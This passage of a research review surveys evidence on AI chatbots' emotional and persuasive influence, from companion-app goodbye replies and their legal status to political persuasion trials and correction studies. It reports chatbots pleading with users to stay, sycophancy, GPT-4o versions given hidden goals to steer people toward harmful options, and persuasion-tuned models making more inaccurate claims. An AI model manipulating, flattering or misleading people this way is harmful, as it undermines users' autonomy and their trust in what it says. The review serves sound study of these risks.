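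On average, people became slightly less lonely over the month and socialised a little less. Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes, because everyone in the trial used a chatbot. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who joined finished the trial, and those who dropped out may have reacted differently.

Phang and colleagues also used software to analyse more than three million real ChatGPT conversations. Even among heavy users of its voice mode, most people rarely had emotional conversations, but a few had them more than half the time. An average across all users could therefore miss a serious effect on this small group.

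### Influence on use and influence on belief

Keeping someone in a conversation is different from changing their mind, and *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) treats relationship-seeking and persuasion as separate capabilities. Regular use doesn't necessarily change people's politics, either. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a trial in which an assistant sometimes argued for one side on universal basic income, although only 44% of the people assigned to this assistant for eight weeks ever had such a conversation.

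Kirk and colleagues did find a change in one belief. After a month, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions were 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI is conscious or has feelings. They were also 11 points more likely to say that it seems conscious. A single conversation had no significant effect a month later on the belief that AI is conscious or has feelings.

This is persuasion in the broad sense, but it may not be an effect of emotional tone. The warmer versions were more likely to claim feelings and experiences, so people may have believed what the chatbot told them about itself. To separate the effect of tone from the effect of these claims, researchers would need to test a warm chatbot that denies being conscious. The study measured the belief at the end of the month and didn't try to correct it, so it can't show how stable the belief was.

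The evidence on trust is weaker. Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted ChatGPT more tended to become more emotionally dependent on it. This was an exploratory correlation, so trust could lead to dependence or result from it.

The British trial could provide a better test. In the policy conversations, the chatbot argued for a proposal, and people rated their support before and after. The researchers also recorded whether the chatbot influenced people's moral judgements and donations to charity, and they plan to publish the results on influence separately. They will still have to separate the effects of warmth from those of agreement, because the model's rate of sycophancy on a standard test rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used.

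### Whether the law covers the goodbye replies

The EU's AI Act comes closest to banning these replies. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

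A chatbot that begs a user to stay might meet the first two conditions, but an extra minute of conversation is hardly significant harm. Regulators would have a stronger case if they could show that months of such replies had made someone ill or cut them off from other people. Article 5 also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. That could protect children, but again only from significant harm.

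California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. Companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be children to take a break. These rules don't prohibit a chatbot from pleading with an adult to stay in a conversation.

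Most of the hundreds of chatbot bills in other American states also focus on disclosure, according to Karpas. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told her that very few users mistake a chatbot for a person, and that knowing that it's a chatbot doesn't stop them from responding emotionally. The goodbye experiments support this, since people knew that Jessie was an AI companion and still stayed longer.

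De Freitas and colleagues argue that the replies also fit the US Federal Trade Commission's description of dark patterns, which are designs that undermine consumers' autonomy. That description comes from a staff report, which isn't binding. The commission can sue companies for unfair practices, but it would have to show that the replies cause substantial injury that users can't reasonably avoid. This is difficult to show when users can close the app.

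## Emotional wording in AI-written messages and arguments

Companies design companion apps to be emotional, but people also ask ordinary chatbots to edit essays, explain the news and write persuasive messages. These tasks don't require much emotion, so it matters how much the chatbots add anyway and whether it changes what readers think.

### How emotional AI text is when nobody asks for emotion

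*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each essay, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with and without the comments, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. They measured emotion by counting words from a standard list of words associated with feelings.

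The students' revisions typically changed the share of emotional words by less than 5%. The models raised the share of positive words by 37–54% and that of negative words by 24–38%. The paper's introduction overstates this as roughly a doubling.

Counting words measures tone only crudely. "Fatal" may count as negative in both a plea and a table of statistics. The models also cut pronouns by 40–60% and added many adjectives, which packs more content into each sentence. That alone could raise the share of words on the emotion word list, so some of the increase may reflect denser writing rather than stronger feeling. The revised essays also scored higher for analytical language.

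More emotional words don't necessarily mean a stronger opinion. In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Those who relied heavily on GPT-4o mini were 69% more likely to produce a neutral essay than those who wrote without AI. The heavy users chose to rely on the model, so they may have cared less about the question to begin with.

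Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated everyday conversations by turning popular Reddit posts on marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge into questions for five chatbots, with software playing the users. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked all the replies, including its own, for 40 persuasion techniques. It found at least one in all but 3 of the 7,657 replies. But the techniques include encouraging the user and giving a logical reason, so a reply can contain one without being an attempt to change the user's mind.

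Logical appeals appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies. Emotional techniques were concentrated in conversations about mental health, where 53.1% of replies encouraged the user, compared with 19.6% overall. Reddit users who had answered the same posts used logical appeals in 22.6% of their comments, and their rate of appeals to negative emotions was 10.3 percentage points higher than the models' rate.

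Qwen3 appealed to positive emotions 11.1 points more often than the average across the five chatbots, while Claude Sonnet 4 relied more on logic and evidence. When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to be as persuasive as possible, the share of replies with logical appeals rose to 77.4%, and the models almost stopped inviting users to reflect on the question for themselves.

These results suggest that unprompted emotion in AI text is often supportive and comes with a lot of argument. Neither study compares models before and after preference training, so we can't tell from them whether raters' preference for a positive tone is the cause.

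### Adding emotion to bad arguments

Emotional wording might mislead people by making the flaws in an argument harder to notice. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025) tested this with arguments that each contained one of five common fallacies, such as attacking a person instead of their claim. The researchers had language models add emotion while keeping the premises and conclusion the same. The models either swapped in loaded words, added a sentence that evoked a mental image, or added a short personal story. The researchers also tried vivid language but dropped it because it often disrupted the reasoning.

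In an invented example, the original argument is "The council put up new streetlights in March, and burglaries fell in April. The lights must have stopped the burglars." With loaded words, it becomes "The council finally put up new streetlights in March, and the terrifying break-ins fell in April. The lights must have stopped those vicious predators." The version with imagery keeps the original wording and adds "Picture your children sleeping safely at last." All three versions have the same flaw, because burglaries might have fallen for some other reason.

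Chen and colleagues took 200 fallacious arguments and made four emotional versions of each, giving 1,000 arguments. Three people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, judged each argument. They named the fallacy if they saw one, chose the emotion they felt most strongly, and rated how convincing the argument was from 1 to 5. Each batch of 50 arguments had the same three judges, so at most 60 people took part.

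The judges labelled about 91% of the original arguments as fallacious, compared with about 86% of the emotional versions. They were also worse at naming the type of fallacy in the emotional versions. Their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed fallacies and wrong labels, fell 14.5%, from 0.563 to about 0.48.

Some of this drop may have nothing to do with emotion. When the researchers checked a sample of rewritten arguments before the main experiment, 89% still contained the original fallacy. For the other 11%, a judge who gave a different label may have been right. The sample included the vivid language that the researchers later dropped, so the problem was probably smaller in the main experiment.

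Performance also varied with what the judges felt.

| Emotion the judge felt most strongly | F1 score for naming the fallacy |
|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0.528 |
| Anger | 0.501 |
| Surprise | 0.464 |
| Disgust | 0.461 |
| None | 0.437 |
| Sadness | 0.337 |
| Fear | 0.283 |

Fear was associated with a 35% lower score than feeling no emotion, and sadness with a 23% lower score, although the result for sadness narrowly missed statistical significance. Enjoyment was associated with significantly better scores than fear or sadness, but not significantly better scores than no emotion.

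The researchers didn't control what people felt, so these results are correlations. Someone who misses the flaw in a frightening argument has more reason to be frightened by it, so the mistake could cause the fear. Judges also reported fear less often than any other emotion, which makes its score less reliable.

On average, the emotional versions were rated only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing than the originals, and 59% of all ratings in the experiment were the lowest possible. Loaded words and personal stories reduced the F1 score by about the same amount, but the stories made arguments slightly more convincing, while the loaded words made them slightly less so. Readers can evidently disbelieve an argument without identifying what is wrong with it.

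### Changing the emotion in ordinary arguments

The low ratings could result from using such weak arguments. In an earlier experiment, *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (Chen and Eger, 2025) used more ordinary arguments, in English and German, from parliamentary debates, an online portal and a curated collection of human-written arguments. Chen and Eger had GPT-4o make emotional arguments calmer and calm arguments more emotional. People who compared a sample of the rewrites with the originals rated how well they kept the same content at 4.5 out of 5 on average.

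Five people then compared each version with a different argument for the same side and said which was more convincing. Changing the emotion made no difference to the verdict in 54–62% of cases, depending on where the arguments came from.

When emotion did matter, its effect depended on the source of the arguments. In the parliamentary debates, it helped more often than it hurt, by an average of 8 percentage points. In the arguments from the online portal, it helped and hurt equally often, each in about 18% of cases. In the remaining collection, which covered subjects such as health, law and finance, it hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%. Chen and Eger suggest that these subjects often call for factual evidence, which would make emotion less useful.

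This method can miss small effects, because an argument can become more convincing without overtaking its rival. It can also exaggerate effects, because people who compare the same two arguments twice don't always give the same answer, so some of the apparent changes are probably noise. The difference between how often emotion helped and how often it hurt is therefore a better guide than either figure alone, and it suggests that emotion gives a modest advantage in political debate.

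### Single messages about real policies

People can find an argument convincing without changing their minds. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) measured changes of opinion in three experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022. People rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read one message, and rated the policy again. Some read a message of roughly 200 words that GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 had written in favour of the policy. A control group read about an unrelated topic, such as the history of skiing. In the first two experiments, others read messages written by members of the public. In at least the first, these writers were competing for a $100 prize.

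| Policy | Effect of AI messages | Effect of human messages |
|---|---|---|
| Public smoking ban | 3.62 points | 3.36 points |
| Assault weapons ban | 1.81 points | 2.35 points |
| Carbon tax, child tax credit, parental leave or voter registration | 3.15 points | Not tested |

The differences between the AI and human messages were not statistically significant. The models tested are now very old, so the figures are a poor guide to how persuasive current models are.

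Bai and colleagues told the model to write something persuasive, and afterwards asked readers what they thought of the author. Readers rated the AI messages' authors as better informed, more logical, less angry and less inclined to tell stories than the human authors, although about 94% of them thought they were reading a person's work. The study didn't compare emotional AI messages with logical ones, though some researchers cite it as evidence that the emotional ones persuade less.

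Bai and colleagues then estimated that seeming logical, well informed or calm each accounted for at most 0.4 points of the AI messages' persuasive effect relative to the human ones, though they warn that this kind of analysis can't establish causes. They also used software to compare the overall emotional tone of the AI and human messages and found no significant difference. The study therefore shows that a fairly dispassionate message can persuade about as well as a more personal one, but it doesn't show that removing emotion makes a message more persuasive.

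The AI messages worked best on people who already supported the policy. The effect grew by about half a point for every 10 points of initial support. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, reports that Robb Willer, one of the researchers, doesn't think effects this small would destabilise society but worries that reinforcing existing beliefs could increase polarisation.

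People gave their second rating soon after reading a single message, so the experiments can't show whether the change lasted or whether more messages would have added to it.

Other attempts to make AI text more persuasive have also had little success. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither messages tailored to the reader nor interactions meant to make people think harder were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

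In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied the style more directly. They asked 320 people to judge whether students had passed a class or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

Only the neutral explanations significantly increased how often people followed the prediction, compared with seeing the prediction alone. The extremely persuasive ones used exaggerated and manipulative language, and people took much longer to answer after reading them. None of the explanations made people's answers more accurate. The styles differed in more than emotion, but the experiment shows that more forceful persuasion does not always add influence.

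### Why more emotion may not mean more persuasion

One reason is that readers often don't feel the emotion a text expresses, so the text can hardly persuade them through it. In the fallacy experiment, the judges reported an emotion for only 51.6% of the arguments, even though four in five were emotional rewrites.

Emotion can also move readers in opposite directions. A sentence about sleeping children may win over one person and make another suspect that the writer has no better argument. If these reactions are equally common, the average will stay the same even though many readers have changed their views. On the online portal, emotion helped and hurt at equal rates, which fits this explanation but also fits random variation.

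When emotional wording hides a flaw, it affects only the readers who would otherwise have noticed the flaw. In the fallacy experiment, people rated an argument about one standard deviation more convincing when they saw no fallacy in it. Emotional wording reduced the share of arguments labelled fallacious by about 5 percentage points. If missing the flaw fully explained the higher ratings, average convincingness should have risen by about 0.05 × 1, or 0.05 standard deviations, and Chen and colleagues measured a rise of 0.04.

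Most of a message's persuasive effect may also come from its facts and reasons. Both versions of a message usually share these, so changing the tone would not change the main source of persuasion. Experiments on political conversations with AI test this more directly by varying how much information the model gives.

These experiments could still underestimate the effect of emotion in everyday life. The researchers paid people to take part, so even dull messages were read. Outside an experiment, people might be more likely to open, finish or share an emotional message. It could then change more minds in total without being more persuasive to any one reader.

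### A hidden goal, with and without psychological tactics

Emotional pressure might work better in a conversation, where a chatbot can adapt to the person. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people each talked to one of three versions of GPT-4o. The first was neutral and tried to help the user. The second had a hidden goal of steering the user towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

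Participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included a product that probably didn't exist and a cheap one with a costly subscription. Participants rated each option from 1 to 10, talked to the chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The table shows the share of cases in which they switched to a harmful option.

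| Version of the chatbot | Purchases | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The paper's summary gives slightly different figures for purchases, 35.8% for the neutral version and 62.3% for the hidden goal, but in both sets of figures the hidden goal made a large difference and the tactics added nothing to it. The ratings were less consistent. With the tactics, the chatbot changed people's ratings more for purchases but less for emotional problems. Each of the six groups had only about 39 people, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of the tactics.

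The study also didn't compare emotional with unemotional persuasion. Sabour and colleagues told both manipulative versions of the chatbot to consider the user's emotions and personality-related weaknesses, so the version without the list of tactics could still use emotional pressure. The list also included unemotional tactics, such as changing the subject. The neutral version had different aims, so the large gap between it and the others reflects what the chatbots recommended as well as how they spoke.

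When the chatbot used the tactics, it used pleasant ones more often. It tried to make people feel good in 45.8% of its replies about emotional problems, but guilty in only 5.1%. The tactics may also have made some people more suspicious. In the purchase scenarios, 28.9% of people who talked to the version with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those who talked to the version with only the hidden goal. Few people noticed such signs in the emotional scenarios, with or without the tactics.

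The much larger experiments by Akbulut and colleagues show that manipulative tactics sometimes help. In the finance experiments, telling Gemini to use manipulative cues made people more likely to strengthen a view they already leaned towards, but not more likely to switch sides. In the health experiments, it did make them more likely to switch. Neither effect appeared in the public policy experiments, and using more manipulative cues didn't consistently make the model more successful.

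People may be easier to influence in finance and health experiments because they have no settled opinion to defend. Akbulut and colleagues invented the investment funds and food supplements, and Sabour and colleagues used unnamed products. But many Americans have firm views on guns, and Bai and colleagues found their smallest effect on that subject. Sabour and colleagues also asked people to choose on behalf of an imaginary user, so a bad choice had no consequences for them.

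Akbulut and colleagues partly addressed this last problem by letting people stake a small bonus on the investment plan they had chosen. People who had talked to Gemini were more likely to stake the bonus than those who had read a set of cards that also favoured one fund. But telling Gemini to be manipulative did not significantly change how many people staked it.

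## What persuades in political conversations with AI

Telling a model to use manipulative tactics often made it no more persuasive, so its arguments must also have worked in some other way. The best evidence on how they worked comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). It compared eight ways of arguing and is probably the largest public study of AI persuasion so far.

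Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults took part in the study's three experiments. Most of them talked to one of 19 language models, which ranged from a version of Qwen small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. The model argued for one of 707 political positions, on subjects such as healthcare, immigration and housing. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers measured changes in opinion on the usual 100-point scale and compared them with a control group's.

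### Facts, stories and values

In each conversation, the model received one of eight randomly chosen instructions. The basic instruction, "Be as persuasive as you can", moved people by 8.34 points. The table compares the other seven with it.

| Instruction | What the model had to do | Effect compared with the basic instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Present plenty of facts and evidence | +2.29 points |
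| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and tell compelling stories | At most +1.37 points |
| Norms | Show that other people, especially similar ones, agree | At most +1.37 points |
| Debate | Combine techniques from debates in the British Parliament | At most +1.37 points |
| Combined | Choose freely among all the strategies | At most +1.37 points |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the person's own values | Significantly worse |
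| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views before arguing | Significantly worse |

Here, facts persuaded people more than stories, shared values or rapport did, and two of the psychological strategies did worse than no strategy. Some theories of political psychology predict the opposite, because they hold that people reject evidence that threatens their group. Tailoring the argument to the person's background and opinions added only 0.43 points.

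The setting may have put the less persuasive strategies at a disadvantage. Campaigners use deep canvassing on doorsteps, where they have time to listen. In a nine-minute chat, every question about the other person's views leaves less time for arguments. A chatbot also has no personal experiences, so people may discount its stories. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which strategies work for a chatbot than about which work for a person.

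### What the number of claims explains

The researchers also used GPT-4o to count the factual claims in more than 91,000 conversations. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. The information instruction produced the most claims, and instructions that produced more claims generally persuaded more. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion across all conditions.

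A computer assigned the model's instructions at random, so the groups of people who talked to it under each instruction were similar, and any difference in their final opinions must come from the instruction or from chance. If the researchers had instead let conversations run freely and compared those with many facts to those with few, they couldn't have ruled out differences between the people. Open-minded people might have asked for more evidence and also changed their minds more easily, whatever the model said.

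But the computer picked the instructions, not the number of claims. A model told to give facts may also write longer, more confident or better organised replies, and these differences could account for some of the persuasion. The correlation of 0.76 between the number of claims and persuasion across the instructions is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

The experiment leaves the question about emotion largely open. None of the eight instructions told the model to stir people's feelings, and none kept the facts the same while changing the tone. Facts can also be moving. "Eleven children at your local school came in hungry this morning" can be checked, and it may upset a reader more than a story would. Part of the advantage of information could therefore be emotional. Separating the effects of information and emotion would take an experiment with four groups, in which the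 model gives many or few facts in a plain or stirring tone.

Simon describes a study in *Nature* in which Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk to an AI that supported one of the leading election candidates. The conversations changed people's preferences more than traditional video adverts do, and relevant facts and evidence seemed to be what persuaded them. Scientific American reports that the chatbots were less persuasive when they didn't support their arguments with evidence. This shows that evidence helps, but not whether adding emotion would have made the chatbots more persuasive.

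### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of quantity alone in their later comparison of AI with human persuaders. They gave the AI the information instruction and matched it against five groups of people. One group consisted of selected members of the public who had beaten about 90% of their rivals in a persuasion tournament. Another consisted of debaters, including four world champions, who helped choose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research. Most of the debaters later returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place.

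| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Selected members of the public | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The researchers therefore made a version of the AI that wrote about as briefly and slowly as a debater. It made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with the coached debaters.

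People who talked to the restricted AI rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower each, but rated how well it understood them only about 7 points lower. The AI's advantage thus seems to come more from information than from rapport. But the restriction removed words as well as claims, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered. When the researchers analysed both together, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

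The human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or attentive listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. This is weaker evidence than the results from randomly assigned instructions, because the persuaders chose their own approaches, perhaps to suit the person they were talking to.

It isn't clear why more claims persuade people. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular person cares about. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without weighing any of them. The last possibility is worrying because participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the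 persuader had lied.

### Training a model to persuade

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also tuned two versions of Llama 3.1, one much larger than the other, to be more persuasive. One method was supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The other used a reward model, which the researchers trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest.

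The table shows the results, together with a comparison of two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained differently.

| Change to the model | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama with the reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 percentage points |
| Llama with supervised fine-tuning | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 percentage points |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 points | −12.53 percentage points |

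The reward model raised the smaller Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which made Llama at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice between them to matter much.

This directly tests what happens when developers reward influence. The reward favoured replies with more facts, but the Llama models made only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points they gained. The reward model must also have favoured other persuasive features, and emotional tone could be one of them.

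The newer GPT-4o has the same date, 27 March 2025, as the somewhat sycophantic version that OpenAI restored in the April 2025 rollback. If they are the same model, training that made ChatGPT more agreeable may also have made it more persuasive. But its advantage over the older version was largest under the information instruction, when it made more than 25 claims per conversation, which suggests that its extra persuasiveness came largely from facts, or things that sounded like facts.

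Under that instruction, only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. A claim counted as accurate if a version of GPT-4o with web search scored it above 50 out of 100. In the 500 conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, the AI moved people by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. About 30% of its claims in those conversations were inaccurate, nearly twice the usual rate.

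The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, suggests that models run out of reliable facts as they add more claims and then turn to weaker material. If so, rewarding persuasion could make a model less truthful even if developers never reward false claims.

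### How long the changes last

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month. In one experiment, the effect of talking to GPT-4o had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, so 36% of it remained. In another set of conversations, it had fallen from 9.0 points to 3.8, so 42% remained.

Some people in the first of these experiments read a 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of talking to it. The message moved them by 6.1 points, of which 3.0 remained after a month. Conversation was clearly more persuasive at first, but a month later the two effects were almost the same. This comparison covers one model, and the estimates are uncertain by more than a point either way, but it weakens the idea that conversation is much more persuasive than a written message. It also partly reconciles these experiments with those of Argyle and colleagues, who found no clear advantage for interactive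 messages.

In the comparison with expert persuaders, about a seventh of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and the AI's lead over them shrank to 1.5 points. A campaign that talks to voters in spring therefore can't count on much of the effect lasting until autumn, whether it uses AI or human persuaders.

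These averages combine the different ways of arguing, so they can't show whether the effect of a story fades more slowly than that of a list of facts. They also measure how long the effect lasts, but not how well it resists correction.

### Getting people to act

Political campaigns may care more about donations, signatures and votes than about opinions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both opinions and actions in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI tried to persuade each person to sign a real petition on an issue such as child poverty, facial recognition or the treatment of pigs. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

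The conversations lasted about seven minutes. Compared with people who talked to an AI about a neutral subject, participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. In the first experiment, they were also more willing to give money to the organisation, although the extra donations averaged only 8 pence.

The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. How much people said they had learned strongly predicted how far their opinions moved, but not whether they signed.

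One strategy in the second experiment was explicitly emotional. The AI was instructed to arouse empathy and moral outrage by using vivid imagery, describing other people's experiences, and presenting the issue as an injustice.

| Strategy | Increase in signing |
|---|---|
| All strategies combined | 23.7 points |
| Planning when and how to sign | 21.2 points |
| Moving from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 points |
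| Emotion, anticipated regret, identity, or evidence that individual actions work | Between 16.2 and 20.6 points |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 points |

Presenting facts about the issue changed opinions more than any other strategy but got the fewest signatures. The emotional strategy changed opinions less than facts did, which is more direct evidence against the power of emotional persuasion than the earlier storytelling result. It also wasn't one of the three best strategies for getting signatures. With only about 1,000 people per strategy, a difference of two or three points between strategies could be chance. The small differences in signatures also make it harder to detect a link between opinions and actions.

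The AI changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, and got signatures mostly from those who did. Supporters already agree but need a reason to act today, and a stirring appeal might provide one without affecting their beliefs.

AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a commentary from an American think tank, argues that evidence-led chatbots challenge the conventional wisdom that campaigns should appeal to fear, anger and hope. It also notes that campaign emails and texts are meant to get people to donate, sign or vote. Emotional appeals could be reasonable for that purpose even if they are poor at changing minds, which may explain why campaigns write so emotionally.

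Facts about what an action will achieve can also motivate people. In the last experiment of the comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional fundraisers ask people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI mainly explained what a donation would do. Compared with a neutral conversation, it raised an extra 21.3 pence per person, while the fundraisers raised an extra 6.6 pence.

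People also rated the AI as more emotionally moving than the fundraisers. But they rated it higher on all seven persuasive qualities in the survey, so the emotion rating may only reflect that they felt more convinced. The AI's instructions didn't focus on emotion, which shows that a message can stir people's feelings without being designed to. When the researchers offered people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

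### A warning before the conversation

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a simple defence in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking with an AI about politics, some participants read a short warning that language models can sound confident while being wrong, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. The AI then argued against each participant's view, or took a random side if the participant had no strong view.

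The warning reduced the change in people's opinions by about 48%, or roughly two points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the AI would take made no significant difference. The warning didn't significantly reduce their trust in AI in general.

Some of the change in the unwarned group may not have been persuasion, since people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the second time. If so, the warning removed more than half of the AI's real influence. But people who have just read about manipulation may be reluctant to admit that a chatbot changed their mind. Everyone answered right after the conversation, so the experiments don't show how long the protection lasts.

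In one experiment, the AI used either factual or emotional arguments, chosen at random. Orchinik and Rand designed the study to test the warning, not to compare the strength of the arguments. The warning's effect did not vary significantly across topics and types of argument, so there is no sign that it worked less well against emotional appeals. But only two of their 32 estimates bear on that comparison.

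Distrust can also make people less receptive to accurate corrections. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to GPT-4.1 about a false economic belief that they held. A short warning that the model was biased against their party reduced the effect of its correction by 28%. A useful warning would make people doubt weak claims more than strong ones, and a smaller average change in belief can't show whether that happened.

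### Influence outside paid experiments

Simon argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. The participants in these experiments were paid to discuss politics, whereas most people can close a campaign's chatbot after one message. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 for each voter it wins over, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That would save a campaign money, but it wouldn't transform elections.

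The low price of AI gives little reason to expect anything like a 13-point change across the electorate. In the eight-week trial on universal basic income, most people assigned to the persuasive assistant never had a persuasive conversation. AISI also doubts that people would choose the long, fact-filled discussions that worked best in its experiments.

There are good replies to parts of this case. People in the 2025 experiments could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, yet they averaged seven. The effect that remained after five to ten months is also hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, including about politics, so the companies behind them don't have to win attention the way a campaign does.

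But most of those chatbots are not instructed to change anyone's mind, so their influence depends on what they say by default. Small effects could also matter if people have many conversations with the same slant. Nobody yet knows whether such effects add up or whether people stop listening.

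## Psychology experiments on feelings that outlast a correction

Studies of AI persuasion mostly measure how quickly a change of opinion fades, and few try to correct it. Psychologists have studied corrections for decades, using reports and messages that people wrote. Their experiments suggest that someone can accept a correction and still reason from the false claim, or still dislike the person who was falsely accused.

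### How researchers measure continued influence

In a standard experiment on the continued influence effect, people read a report that gives a cause for an event, such as a fire. Some then read a retraction saying the cause was wrong, while a control group doesn't. Everyone then answers memory questions, which check whether people noticed the retraction, and inference questions, which ask about the event without mentioning the cause. Researchers count how many answers to the inference questions still rely on the retracted cause.

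Ecker (2015), a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, gives the example of a report that a new vaccine caused a spike in seizures, followed by a review that found no connection. Researchers might then ask an inference question, such as what the health service should do next. Someone who remembers the review but answers "test vaccines more carefully" may still be relying on the report. Other people would give that answer without having read the report, so it helps to include a group that never reads about the vaccine.

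The influence that remains after a retraction is usually small. In a 2020 meta-analysis of 32 studies with 6,527 people in total, Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrected claims still had an average effect equivalent to a correlation of 0.05.

According to Ecker, a retraction leaves a gap in people's understanding of the event, and they would rather fill it with a wrong cause than leave it empty. The Association for Psychological Science's *Piecing Together the Flight 370 Narrative* quotes an example from him and his colleagues. People may still believe that a suspect is guilty after hearing his alibi, but they believe it much less if they also hear about another suspect.

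### Are emotive claims harder to retract?

Ecker, Lewandowsky and Apai (2011), in *Terrorists brought down the plane!*, tested whether emotion makes a retraction less effective. In three experiments, people read a report of an invented plane crash that blamed either a terrorist attack or bad weather. A later message retracted this explanation, and some versions of the message added that investigators had found a faulty fuel tank.

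The choice of cause affected how people said they felt, but not how much they relied on that cause after it was retracted. A retraction alone didn't work reliably, but people gave up the original explanation more readily when they had the fuel tank as a replacement.

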